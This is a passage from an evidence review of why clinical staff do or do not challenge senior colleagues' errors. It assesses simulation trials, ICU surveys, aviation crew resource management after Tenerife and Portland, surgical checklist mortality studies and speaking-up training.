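In *Gender, power and leadership*, Pattni, Bould and Hayter (2017) varied the consultant's gender but kept the mistakes the same. They randomly assigned 29 respiratory therapists to assist either a male or a female anaesthetist, who then mismanaged a patient whom nobody could intubate or oxygenate. The median score for a therapist's best challenge was 4 with the woman and 3 with the man (p = 0.017). The medians for the sum of each therapist's scores were further apart, at 11 and 4. Nobody who worked with the man scored above 3 for any challenge, so none of them pressed an objection.

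This effect is larger than Friedman's, though measured in fewer people, and it appeared without any change in what the anaesthetist said about teamwork. But an experiment of this kind also compares particular actors, so if one man and one woman played all the sessions, differences in their height, voice or acting could explain some of the gap. Ruling that out would require several actors of each gender.

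It is also unclear whether the therapists found the woman more approachable or granted her less authority, because the experiment included no correct orders. Either would help the patient when the anaesthetist is wrong. But when she is right, a woman whose staff grant her less authority will have to defend more of her good decisions than a man would, often in an emergency. In the Ontario interviews, a resident who was five feet tall described a similar problem for the person speaking up. She was sure that a team would take a six-foot-five man's opinion over hers if both said the same thing.

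### What rudeness does

Rudeness may also stop juniors from noticing that anything is wrong. Cheney's *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance* reports on a trial that randomly assigned 76 anaesthesia residents at three American teaching hospitals to a courteous or a rude surgeon. During a simulated keyhole operation, the patient began to bleed where nobody could see it. The resident had to recognise the bleeding from the falling blood pressure, treat it and tell the surgeon.

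The rude surgeon was impatient and dismissive, but did not shout, swear or threaten anyone. Five anaesthetists who reviewed the script agreed that residents were very likely to meet such behaviour in training. Samuel DeMaria, one of the researchers, gave Cheney the example of calling people by their job instead of their name.

Raters judged from the usable videos that 31 of the 34 residents with the courteous surgeon (91 per cent) performed as well as a resident should, against 21 of the 33 with the rude one (64 per cent). The residents with the rude surgeon scored lower for vigilance, diagnosis, communication and patient management. They were slower to give fluids and call for blood, and less likely to ask for help. About 65 per cent of them thought the atmosphere had harmed performance, but they rated their own performance much the same as the other group rated theirs.

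The raters did not know what the trial was about, but they could presumably hear the surgeon. A tense recording may make everyone in it look worse. That could inflate the gap in communication scores, though it doesn't explain missing fluids well.

This trial didn't directly test speaking up, because the surgeon made no mistake for the resident to correct. Vauk, Seelandt and colleagues (2022) did measure it in a randomised simulation, and their title states the result: *Exposure to incivility does not hinder speaking up*. Both findings can be right, because a resident who is preoccupied with the surgeon's temper may miss a slow bleed yet still object to an obvious error. DeMaria, however, expects rudeness to affect both noticing problems and speaking up, because people instinctively avoid somebody who has been rude to them.

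If a surgeon is curt, team members who are willing to object could still stay silent because they have noticed less.

### Inclusive leaders in intensive care

Simulations are too short to show the habits a ward forms over years. For *Making it safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada. They introduced the term leader inclusiveness for what leaders say and do to invite other people's contributions and show appreciation for them. They argued that leaders need to do both, because staff who are never asked for their view will assume nobody wants it, and those who are asked and then ignored won't offer it again.

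Nurses, respiratory therapists and other non-physicians rated the doctors in charge on three statements, one of which was that physicians ask for input from other professional groups. Nembhard and Edmondson left out the doctors' ratings of themselves because leaders may think they are inclusive when nobody else does. Everyone also rated how safe they felt raising problems.

Physicians felt the most psychologically safe, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. The gap varied between units and was smaller where staff rated the doctors as inclusive, mostly because the nurses and therapists there felt safer. Differences in inclusiveness accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in psychological safety between units. Staff in units with more psychological safety were also more engaged in projects to improve care, and the link between inclusiveness and engagement largely disappeared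 once the researchers controlled for psychological safety. This pattern is consistent with inclusive doctors making staff feel safer, and staff taking part more because they feel safe.

The ratings all came from the same survey, so the result could also arise because people who like their unit rate everything about it highly. Confident nurses might also prompt doctors to consult them more. Fewer than half of the staff replied, and all the units had volunteered for an improvement programme. The most important limitation is that the study measured enthusiasm for improvement projects rather than how often nurses corrected doctors.

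In *Psychological Safety in Intensive Care Unit Rounding Teams*, Diabes, Ervin and colleagues (2021) also looked at what happened to patients. They surveyed staff in 12 Pennsylvania intensive care units every weekday for two weeks and collected 553 responses from 270 people. Staff again felt safer on days when they rated the leader as more inclusive, and they felt slightly less safe when overworked. How often they had worked with that day's senior doctor made no difference.

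But teams that felt safer were no more likely to give patients two recommended forms of care: gentle ventilator settings for injured lungs and a daily test of whether the patient could breathe unaided. If anything, they were less likely to do so, though the differences were not statistically significant.

This result counts against any simple claim that teams that feel safer give better care, but it counts less against the value of speaking up. Most teams already gave the breathing test to every eligible patient, which left them no room to improve, and the teams differed only moderately in how safe they felt. A team can also omit recommended care because nobody thought of it, and feeling safer would not prevent that.

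Researchers can measure speaking up more directly in trauma teams because they can watch it happen. In *Lead the room*, Succar, Hazime and colleagues (2025) rated videos of 118 real resuscitations at one hospital, each led by a trainee. Team members spoke up more, shared more information and cooperated more under leaders who inspired people or who set tasks and monitored them. They did all three less under passive leadership, which was the most common style. The researchers did not assign leaders to teams, so an experienced team or a straightforward patient could have made the leader look better and the team more talkative. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the surgical teams, where directing people went with more speaking up. Several of the Ontario residents also admired consultants who took firm command in a crisis and changed the plan when someone gave them a reason.

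### Answering a concern

The senior's reply to a junior's concern determines what happens to the patient and affects who speaks up next time. Researchers have studied the person who receives the concern much less than the person who raises it. Long, Jowsey and colleagues (2020), in *The flip side of speaking up*, interviewed 79 qualified surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians in New Zealand operating theatres about being challenged.

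A senior clinician's response to a junior who speaks up can be divided into three phases. Suppose a surgeon is about to close a wound when a nurse says that the swab count is one short. The surgeon first hears the words and the tone. The surgeon then interprets them through beliefs about whether good surgeons lose swabs, whether this nurse is usually right, how hard it was for her to speak up, and how people in this theatre normally talk to each other. Finally, the surgeon replies, and the reply affects the nurse, everyone else who hears it and the patient. A surgeon who thinks that only careless people make mistakes may hear an insult in a sentence that another surgeon hears as a routine check.

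The nurse controls only the first phase, which limits what better wording can achieve. Rank may distort the second phase. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* cites research at credit unions in which supervisors viewed messages from higher-status employees more favourably. However, the New Zealand staff were describing their own conduct, and people seldom report that they snap at colleagues.

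Lemke, Burtscher and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of form and function of speaking up in anaesthesia*, avoided that problem by watching anaesthetic inductions and coding the replies as they occurred. Colleagues answered with a brief approval, a fuller discussion, a rejection, or a gesture without words. A nod can be a good answer when everyone's hands are full, but the speaker may not be able to tell whether it means "I'll do that" or "I heard you".

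A senior clinician can reply well without agreeing, since juniors' doubts are often mistaken. *Identification of the barriers and enablers* treats speaking up as the start of a negotiation for which both people are responsible. They may end it by calling for outside help, or by deciding to carry on as planned while watching for the danger. Suppose a resident questions a dose of potassium. One consultant answers, "It's high because his last result was 2.6. Check me on that." Another answers, "Just give it." If the dose is correct, the patient gets the same treatment from both, but the resident given the second answer learns nothing about potassium and is discouraged from asking again.

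Clinicians' own accounts support this. The same paper cites a study by Szymczak in which clinicians were more likely to speak up if colleagues had received earlier concerns well and thanked them. It also cites British nurses who felt that speaking up was futile after their concerns were ignored or met with hostility during the COVID-19 pandemic. The anaesthetic nurses interviewed for *'More than Just a Personal Assistant'*, an Australian study, described anaesthetists who dismissed their expertise. The nurses coped by accommodating each anaesthetist's preferences and temper and not questioning clinical decisions.

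A dismissive answer may do lasting damage because people who stop speaking up also stop finding out how the senior would respond. Suppose a new nurse thinks a surgeon welcomes 50 per cent of concerns, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen two welcomed and two dismissed. She speaks only if she thinks the chance of a welcome is at least 45 per cent. One dismissal lowers her estimate to 40 per cent, so she stops. The surgeon may only have been having a bad morning and may welcome nine of the next ten concerns, but she won't raise any of them. If the surgeon had welcomed her first concern, her estimate would have risen to 60 per cent, and she would have kept speaking after a later dismissal. On this reasoning, a senior's first few replies to a new colleague matter more than later ones. Everyone else in the room also adjusts their estimate, even though they didn't speak up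 themselves.

Interviews can't show how large this effect is, because staff who already feel ignored may remember dismissals best. A simulation could measure it. Researchers would randomly assign teams to a senior clinician who either welcomes or dismisses a trivial question early in the case. Twenty minutes later, the senior would make a dangerous mistake in both groups. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group objected, including those who had only overheard the first exchange.

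Workshops can improve how seniors respond to juniors only if the seniors attend. *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game* describes an Irish project that planned workshops for senior clinicians alongside a game that taught junior doctors to report safety concerns. At one hospital, only 8 of the 240 consultants came, so the researchers abandoned their plan to measure whether the workshop had changed how seniors responded. Junior doctors there had rated their seniors fairly well for inclusiveness, with an average of 5.4 out of 7, but their answers to the separate questions were so inconsistent with each other that the average may mean little.

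## Crew training, briefings and checklists: from aircraft to hospitals

Airlines began teaching crews to question captains after several crashes in the 1970s in which somebody in the cockpit had noticed the danger. Hospitals later adopted the training, along with airlines' briefings and checklists. Teachers in both fields often start with the accidents at Tenerife and at Portland, Oregon, in which junior crew members spoke up, but too weakly.

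### Tenerife and Portland

On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 was preparing to take off from Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway. Low cloud hid both aircraft from the control tower. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, reproduces the cockpit recordings. When the KLM aircraft was in position, the co-pilot told the captain that they had no clearance yet. The captain said he knew and told him to ask for it. The controller then read out the route to fly after take-off, but this was not permission to take off. The captain released the brakes half a minute after the co-pilot's objection, while the co-pilot was still repeating the route.

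About 20 seconds into the take-off run, the flight engineer, who managed the aircraft's systems, heard Pan Am tell the tower that it would report when it was clear. He asked whether Pan Am wasn't clear, and asked again when the captain didn't catch the question. "Oh, yes," the captain answered emphatically. Nobody objected further, and about 13 seconds later the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

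*Crew resource management in the ICU*, one of many medical articles to use the case, goes too far when it says a steep authority gradient prevented the crew from challenging the captain, because the co-pilot's plain statement had held him back half a minute earlier. Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's great prestige kept the others from objecting again, but they were inferring this about a crew who had all died. The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, also points to strict limits on working hours, the shifting cloud and two radio messages that interfered with each other. The co-pilot had told the tower "we are now at take-off", which the controller took to mean that they were waiting. The investigators made three recommendations, all about obeying clearances exactly and using unambiguous language on the radio, and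 did not mention hierarchy in any of them.

The crew of United Airlines Flight 173 had much longer to speak up. On 28 December 1978, their DC-8 was approaching Portland when the landing gear dropped with a thump and a warning light suggested it had not locked. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the cabin staff prepared passengers for a rough landing. Meanwhile, the plane ran out of fuel (US National Transportation Safety Board, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon*, 1979).

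At about 5.49pm the crew agreed that 5,000 pounds of fuel remained. The aircraft was burning about 220 pounds a minute, so this would last about 23 minutes. The captain then asked for landing figures based on having three or four thousand pounds left after another 15 minutes of flight, but 15 minutes would use 3,300 pounds and leave only 1,700. The flight engineer said there was not enough fuel and that 15 minutes would run them low, but then worked out the figures for 3,000 pounds as asked. The first officer asked several times how much fuel they had. Nobody said how many minutes were left. The engines failed one after another, and the aircraft crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board, including the flight engineer.

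United's manual already told crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice, but apparently nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel. The NTSB recommended assertiveness training for all airline crews, although it could not tell whether the two junior officers had failed to grasp the danger or to communicate it. If they hadn't worked out how many minutes of fuel remained, such training would not have saved the flight. A fixed duty to call out the remaining minutes would have helped in either case.

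### What crew resource management changed

In 1979 NASA held a workshop for airlines on its research into accidents, which traced most of the human errors behind crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. The organisers called the proposed remedy cockpit resource management, and "cockpit" later became "crew" as airlines broadened the training. According to Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, United began the first comprehensive American programme in 1981, modelled on a course for business managers. Pilots analysed their own management styles, and many early courses used games unrelated to flying, such as choosing supplies for survival on the moon. Some pilots dismissed the training as "charm school".

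Later crew resource management (CRM) courses dealt with flying, and airlines opened them to cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. From 1990 the FAA let airlines design their own pilot training if they built CRM into technical instruction and simulator sessions. By the late 1990s Helmreich's group was presenting CRM as a way to manage errors, in which crews should avoid errors, catch those they make, and limit the damage from any they miss.

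CRM as airlines now practise it, together with the procedures around it, changes a good deal besides attitudes:

- **Duties to monitor.** FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004) renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring". This pilot checks the instruments and calls out departures from the plan.
- **Standard phrases.** After Tenerife, controllers stopped using the word "take-off" except when giving or cancelling permission to take off.
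- **Briefings.** The captain sets out the plan and likely problems before a flight or a difficult phase, so that the others know what to expect and can tell when something differs.
- **Recurrent practice.** Crews rehearse in full-flight simulators, review recordings of themselves and repeat the training. US rules require every airline to have an approved programme of initial and recurrent CRM training, according to ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA.
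- **Protected reporting.** Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of errors. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

The FAA also advises airlines to state in their manuals that a pilot will suffer no consequences for appropriately questioning another pilot's decision.

Most of these measures make it easier to speak up without demanding more courage. If the rules require the monitoring pilot to call out any speed more than ten knots too slow, the pilot doesn't have to decide whether a deviation is worth mentioning. The captain has heard the same call from dozens of colleagues, so has no reason to take it as criticism. A required call therefore makes the junior more likely to be right and reduces the personal risk of speaking up. It also helps juniors catch errors they might otherwise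 miss, because looking for them is part of the job.

### Evidence from airlines

*The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome*, a study of surgical teams, describes crew resource management (CRM) as "widely credited with improving the safety of flying". Accident rates have fallen since the 1970s, but airlines also adopted better engines, simulators and collision warnings over the same period.

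Even without those changes, accidents would be too rare to settle the question. An airline that operates 500,000 flights a year and averages one serious accident per million flights can expect five accidents in a decade. If training halves the risk, it can expect two or three in the next decade. But such small numbers vary so much by chance that the airline would still have a 23 per cent probability of seeing no fall. If the training were useless, the airline would have an 18 per cent probability of seeing its accidents fall by half or more. For this reason, Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990), in *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?*, rejected some enthusiasts' claim that falling accident rates at single airlines proved that CRM worked.

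Researchers therefore turned to behaviour. In 1990 Helmreich's group still called the effectiveness of CRM an open question. By 1999 they reported that observers on ordinary flights had seen crews change in the intended ways where training included simulator practice and regular repetition. This is better evidence than good performance in a simulator test, where pilots know they are being graded, though crews probably also behave a little better with an observer in the cockpit. The change was also incomplete, as many pilots ignored their training on double-checking changes to the autopilot's programming.

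Attitudes usually improved after the first course, but not for everyone. In Helmreich's early data, the attitudes of between 3 and 15 per cent of 1,371 airline participants got worse, depending on which of three sets of attitudes he measured. Among 882 US Air Force transport crew, 11 to 17 per cent did. Some of this could be normal week-to-week variation in people's answers. But those whose attitudes got worse also rated the course as less useful and said they were less likely to change, so at least some of them had probably rejected it. Helmreich and colleagues found that every airline had a few such pilots, that their colleagues knew who they were, and that remedial training did little for them. An optional course is likely to miss such people.

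Attitudes also slipped back over several years, even with repeated training. The researchers suspected that managers and examiners had stopped reinforcing the lessons, or that courses for mixed groups of staff had become too general. When asked to define CRM, crews tended to describe it as training to work together better, without mentioning that it was meant to catch errors.

### National culture

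American crew training courses worked less well abroad. Helmreich and colleagues explained this partly through power distance, the psychologist Geert Hofstede's term for how far people in a country accept unequal power. They thought first officers from countries with high power distance might not respond when told to be more assertive.

Some writers went further and blamed particular crashes on national culture. The best-known example is the 1997 Korean Air crash on Guam, which Malcolm Gladwell discussed in *Outliers* (2008). The official investigation found that the first officer and flight engineer had failed to monitor and cross-check the captain. But it also cited the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, and a ground-based altitude warning system that the FAA had restricted. T.K. Park, who writes about Korea, argued in *Culturalism, Gladwell, and Airplane Crashes* that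 Gladwell had quoted the cockpit transcript selectively.

A cultural explanation must also account for the crashes that led to CRM. The Netherlands and the United States both score fairly low for power distance, yet Dutch and American juniors deferred to their captains at Tenerife and Portland. The European pilots in Fischer and Orasanu's study also showed a smaller gap between ranks than attitude surveys had suggested. Culture may well affect how a crew communicates. But in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues distinguish national culture from that of the profession and the airline, and we cannot tell from a single crash which of the three was responsible.

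### Pilots, surgeons and intensive care staff

In *Error, Stress, and Teamwork in Medicine and Aviation* (2000), Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich compared survey answers from 1,033 operating theatre and intensive care staff in five countries with those from more than 30,000 airline crew members. Ninety-seven per cent of pilots and 94 per cent of intensive care staff rejected the idea that junior team members should not question senior ones, but only 55 per cent of consultant surgeons did.

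The gap between pilots' and surgeons' answers does not prove that medicine needs CRM, though people often cite it as proof. Intensive care staff answered almost exactly as the pilots did, although most of them had never had such training. Two decades of CRM had also taught pilots which answer their employers wanted. The pilots included junior officers, whereas the surgeons were all consultants, and senior people in any profession may be less keen on being questioned.

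Later surveys with similar questions gave very different results. In *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, about 91 per cent of anaesthesiology trainees disagreed that juniors should not question seniors. In *Attitudes Toward Patient Safety in Operating Rooms*, which tested a French version of the questionnaire on 303 people, only 30 per cent disagreed and 45 per cent agreed. Yet 95 per cent of the same people thought that senior staff should encourage questions from juniors, so at least four in ten must have held both views. They may have meant that juniors can ask for information but should not challenge decisions. If so, a surgeon could sincerely invite questions and still resent a challenge.

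Teams also don't always follow practices that their members approve of. Nearly all the anaesthesiology trainees thought that team members in charge should say their plans aloud and check that others understood, but about half said this did not usually happen at their hospital.

### Do training and checklists save lives?

Surgical patients die often enough for a large study to detect a moderate effect on mortality, whereas deaths in airline accidents are too rare for this.

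*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily and colleagues, 2010) reports the largest early test of CRM in surgery. The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans, was training its operating theatre staff hospital by hospital. Staff learned to challenge each other over safety risks and to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. Each hospital had two months of preparation, a one-day course and a year of quarterly coaching. The researchers used records of 182,409 operations to compare 74 trained hospitals with 34 not yet trained.

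The World Health Organization introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008. The team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre, and somebody reads out the items, 19 in all. Most are technical, such as confirming the patient's identity and giving antibiotics on time. But team members also introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each state their concerns. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) covered 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after, at eight hospitals in eight countries.

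In 2014, Urbach and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They studied more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

South Carolina then tried a more thorough approach, a voluntary twelve-part programme based on the view that checklists work only if surgical teams change their behaviour. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues describe the programme in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*. Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues published the mortality results in 2017, in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*.

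| Study | Hospitals | Deaths per 1,000 before | Deaths per 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans hospitals | 74 trained | 17 | 14 |
| | 34 not yet trained | 15 | 14 |
| Haynes, eight countries | 8 with checklist | 15 | 8 |
| Urbach, Ontario | 101 with checklist | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| South Carolina | 14 that completed the programme | 33.8 | 28.4 |
| | 44 others | 35.0 | 37.1 |

Deaths fell by 18 per cent in the veterans hospitals that received training and by 7 per cent in the others. After matching similar hospitals, Neily and colleagues estimated that the fall was about 50 per cent larger with training. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a review, gives the reduction in the trained group as almost 50 per cent, which makes it sound as if deaths had nearly halved. The review also cites a dose-response pattern, which supports a real effect, with each further quarter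 of training associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. But the trained hospitals started with more deaths and both groups ended at 14 per 1,000, as might have happened if the trained hospitals had just had a bad year at the start. The study did not randomly assign hospitals to early or late training.

The fall in deaths in the eight-country study was striking, but the study had no control group, so the checklist may not have caused it. Even if it did, it may have worked by getting teams to carry out basic safety steps more often, which helps patients whether or not staff speak up. Teams carried out all six of the steps that the researchers tracked, such as giving antibiotics on time, in 57 per cent of operations with the checklist and 34 per cent without it.

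In Ontario the fall in deaths was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. The checklist may therefore have helped modestly, but the study makes an effect as large as the near-halving Haynes found very unlikely. Complications barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent of operations. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and defenders of the checklist argue that many of them may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. Three months is also a short time to change habits.

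South Carolina's results fit this defence, since deaths fell only at the hospitals that completed the full programme. However, these were 14 of 58 hospitals and they had volunteered, and staff who could complete all twelve steps could probably make other improvements too.

Smaller studies add little. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients in which deaths did not fall. Wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24 to 11.5 per cent, but this was the only significant result among nine outcomes. If a checklist had no effect, nine independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 37 per cent of the time.

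A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Duclos and colleagues randomly assigned whole hospitals to receive team training or not. According to the review of dedicated teams, deaths fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The estimated effect on the odds of death ranged from a 62 per cent reduction to a 72 per cent increase, so the trial neither confirms nor rules out a benefit of the size Neily found. Because deaths also fell without the training, we should be wary of any study that compares only before and after.

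### Did staff speak up more?

None of these studies counted how often juniors spoke up when they saw a senior make a mistake. A fall in deaths therefore does not show that more people spoke up, and since most errors are not fatal, more people could speak up without a visible fall in deaths.

In 2011, Haynes and colleagues published a survey of staff at the eight checklist hospitals about teamwork and safety. The average score rose from 3.91 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. Complications fell further at hospitals where the score rose more, but eight hospitals are too few to show whether either change caused the other or a third factor caused both.

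TeamSTEPPS, a programme developed by US government agencies, comes closer to teaching speaking up itself. It adapts CRM for hospitals and includes the CUS script and the two-challenge rule. In *Does Teamwork Improve Performance in the Operating Room?* (2010), Weaver and colleagues observed surgical teams before and after the training and compared them with an untrained group. Trained teams held more and better briefings and worked together better during operations. These changes in behaviour are stronger evidence than a rise in survey scores, but a team that briefs well can still fail to stop a surgeon who is about to make a mistake.

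Many evaluations rely on surveys. *A human factors intervention in a hospital* surveyed staff in one Norwegian surgical ward before TeamSTEPPS training and 6 and 12 months into the programme. The study had no comparison ward, and the researchers chose this ward partly because its leaders were willing to take part. A design like this can show that staff feel differently about their team, but not whether they would object to a wrong order or whether a less willing ward would respond in the same way.

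Any benefit may also fade. At an American hospital where Forse and colleagues introduced TeamSTEPPS, surgical deaths fell from 2.7 to 1 per cent within nine months but rose to 1.5 per cent a year later. With only one hospital and no control group, chance could explain both the fall and the rise. However, pilots' attitudes slipped back in much the same way.

### Briefings in the middle of an operation

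Surgical teams go through a checklist before the first cut and again when the operation is nearly over, but plans often change in between. Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, studied a briefing for this gap in three Swiss hospitals. At a natural break, the surgeon pauses for 30 to 90 seconds and tells everyone the current status, the next objectives and the problems that might arise, then invites questions. The researchers call it the StOP? protocol, after its four parts.

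The researchers gave questionnaires to the teams in 165 operations before the hospitals adopted the briefing and 206 afterwards, and almost everybody replied. Staff were asked whether they could have raised issues at any time during that operation, and the researchers scored the answers so that 7 meant without any hesitation. The averages below allow for the hospital, the type of surgery and its difficulty.

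| Role | Before | After | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub technicians, who pass instruments | 5.91 | 6.28 | 0.37 (0.09 to 0.66) |
| Anaesthesia staff | 5.75 | 6.09 | 0.34 (0.08 to 0.61) |
| Circulators, who work away from the table | 5.81 | 6.09 | 0.28 (0.03 to 0.54) |
| Residents | 6.07 | 6.06 | −0.01 (−0.36 to 0.34) |

The gains are small, roughly a quarter of the normal spread in people's answers, but most staff already gave high scores, which left little room for improvement. Anaesthesia staff and circulators also felt better informed. They stand furthest from the wound and know least about what the surgeon is doing. Knowing the plan can help them tell when the surgeon departs from it, so the briefing may help at the first two steps from error to correction as well as the fourth.

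Residents reported no change, but they gave high scores from the start, and the confidence interval includes a benefit as large as the one anaesthesia staff reported. Residents may also have been reluctant to admit to hesitating. The result is therefore weak evidence that an invitation from the surgeon can't overcome residents' dependence on the person who assesses them, though that would fit with the Ontario residents' lack of response to a flatter team.

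Staff reported how free they felt to speak up, not what they said or whether they caught an error. They knew about the new briefing, which may have affected their answers, and there was no control group to rule out the effect of other changes over the same months. Teams held the briefing in 96 per cent of the operations, probably in part because a researcher was present. Anaesthesia staff and circulators found it harder to speak up in difficult operations, and the briefing helped no more in those than in easy ones. The same group had earlier reported fewer deaths after hospitals adopted the briefing, but that study was also only a before-and-after comparison.

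### Somewhere else to take a concern

Training and briefings do not help a nurse who has already objected clearly and been overruled. In one such case, at a large hospital in the north-eastern United States, a cardiologist prescribed dofetilide, a heart drug that can cause a dangerous rhythm in patients whose heart takes too long to reset between beats. The patient's heart tracing showed this problem. Nurses and pharmacists knew about it and emphatically told the cardiologist, who insisted on the drug anyway. The patient received it and developed a life-threatening rhythm.

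The hospital concluded that the nurses had lacked a clear way to take their concern further. It drew up an escalation pathway, a list of people outside the immediate team whom staff could call in order, up to the chief medical officer. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of nursing staff that started about a year after the pathway was introduced.

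Of the 128 people who replied, 89 had at some time feared that a clinician's actions could harm a patient. Of these, 48 had hesitated because they did not know whom to contact beyond the clinician and their own supervisor, so lack of courage was at most part of the problem. Long-serving staff reported the same uncertainty about whom to contact as new staff.

Most respondents (79 per cent) said they would refer to the pathway, but 47 per cent were unsure how to use it and only 46 per cent agreed that it had made them more confident. The copies on the walls left out the telephone numbers, so nurses had to get them from the nursing supervisors, who carried them.

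About 9 per cent of the nursing staff replied, and those who had used the pathway may have been more likely to reply. Thirty-four respondents said they had used it. That is about 2 per cent of the hospital's 1,400 nursing staff, but non-respondents may have used it too, so the true share could be far higher. The researchers did not track the calls, so we don't know how many there were, how quickly anyone answered or how many orders changed. A log of calls would show all of this, as well as how often the caller was mistaken.

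### Where the comparison with aviation holds

*Patient safety in dentistry* mentions that operating theatre staff may not know one another, which adds to the risk of error. Pilots at large airlines often haven't met before either, but they can work together at once because they have learned the same procedures and words. Theatre staff often lack that advantage because senior clinicians have their own ways of doing things. Standard procedures would probably help unfamiliar teams more than encouraging them to get to know each other.

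Airlines can also insist on CRM, because a captain who skips recurrent training cannot keep flying passengers, and examiners watch how captains treat their crews. Hospitals usually rely on persuasion, which can achieve little, as the poor attendance at the Irish workshop for consultants shows. The veterans hospitals were closer to the airline model because a national organisation ran the programme and followed it up for a year. CRM's record in aviation is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital can expect from a voluntary afternoon course.

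Captains risk dying in a crash if they ignore a good warning, a danger surgeons don't face. This gives captains a stronger reason to listen, and it may have made pilots readier to accept crew resource management. But junior crew members share the captain's danger and still don't always speak plainly. The flight engineer at Portland, who died in the crash, mentioned the fuel without saying how soon it would run out, and the Air Florida first officer deferred to his captain. People can hint even when their own lives depend on being understood, so a nurse who hints doesn't necessarily care too little about the patient.

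Medicine differs most from aviation in how often the right answer is in doubt. At Portland, anybody could have divided the remaining fuel by the rate at which it was burning. Nobody can calculate in the same way whether a frail patient should have an operation, and a junior who disagrees with a senior clinician may well be wrong. Yet much of hospital work involves facts that staff can check, such as whether a swab is missing, a dose is above the limit, or an oxygen level has been under 90 per cent for three minutes. For these, a hospital can do as airlines did and give one person the duty to watch, fix the point at which that person must speak, and agree beforehand what the senior clinician will do in response.

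## Trials of training staff to speak up

Researchers have tested courses on speaking up that range from a 50-minute workshop to a week-long boot camp. Typically, a teacher explains why people keep quiet, introduces a script such as CUS or the two-challenge rule, and has the participants practise it. To test the course, researchers then stage an error and count how many participants object. Anaesthesia residents did better after training in two studies, but three randomised trials found no significant benefit.

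### Residents who learned to challenge

In *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule* (2009), Pian-Smith and colleagues put anaesthesia residents through simulations in which they had reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist. The residents challenged them more effectively after learning the rule. According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, the researchers had expected much higher scores because they had told the residents that the scenarios would offer chances to speak up.

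The residents were less likely to challenge the circulating nurse than to challenge other colleagues, the opposite of what we would expect from an authority gradient. O'Donovan and McAuliffe suggest that the residents did not appreciate the nurse's role. But each colleague also presented a different problem, and the nurse's may have been harder to recognise or less serious.

Comparing residents with their own earlier performance can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of a second turn in the simulator. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) used a better comparison, between anaesthesia residents who had learned ways to challenge a supervisor's decision and others who had general training in teamwork. Those who had learned to challenge did better in a simulated emergency.

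Both groups had some training, so time away from work and a teacher's attention can't easily explain the gap. Expectation might explain part of it, because a resident who has just learned to challenge supervisors will probably guess what the exercise is about when the supervisor makes a mistake, while a resident who has just taken a teamwork course may be watching for something else.

### Practising anaesthesiologists

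*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of a 50-minute workshop on speaking up for 71 anaesthesiologists who had finished their training. They came from five Boston institutions and were taking a compulsory course in managing crises. The researchers randomly assigned 35 of them to take the workshop before a test scenario and the other 36 to take it afterwards. During the scenario, a surgeon, a circulating nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each gave the participant something to object to. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three events.

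The participants had plenty of room to improve, since only 25 per cent spoke up to the fellow anaesthesiologist. But the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. If 25 per cent of untrained people speak up, a trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to about 57 per cent, but it would miss a rise to 40 per cent about three times in four. Many hospitals would welcome that smaller improvement from a 50-minute workshop.

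In discussions afterwards, participants most often named these hurdles and enablers:

| What made it harder | What made it easier |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the issue | Realising that this was a moment to speak up |
| Stereotypes of others on the team | Having a formula for speaking up |
| Familiarity with the person | Familiarity with the person |
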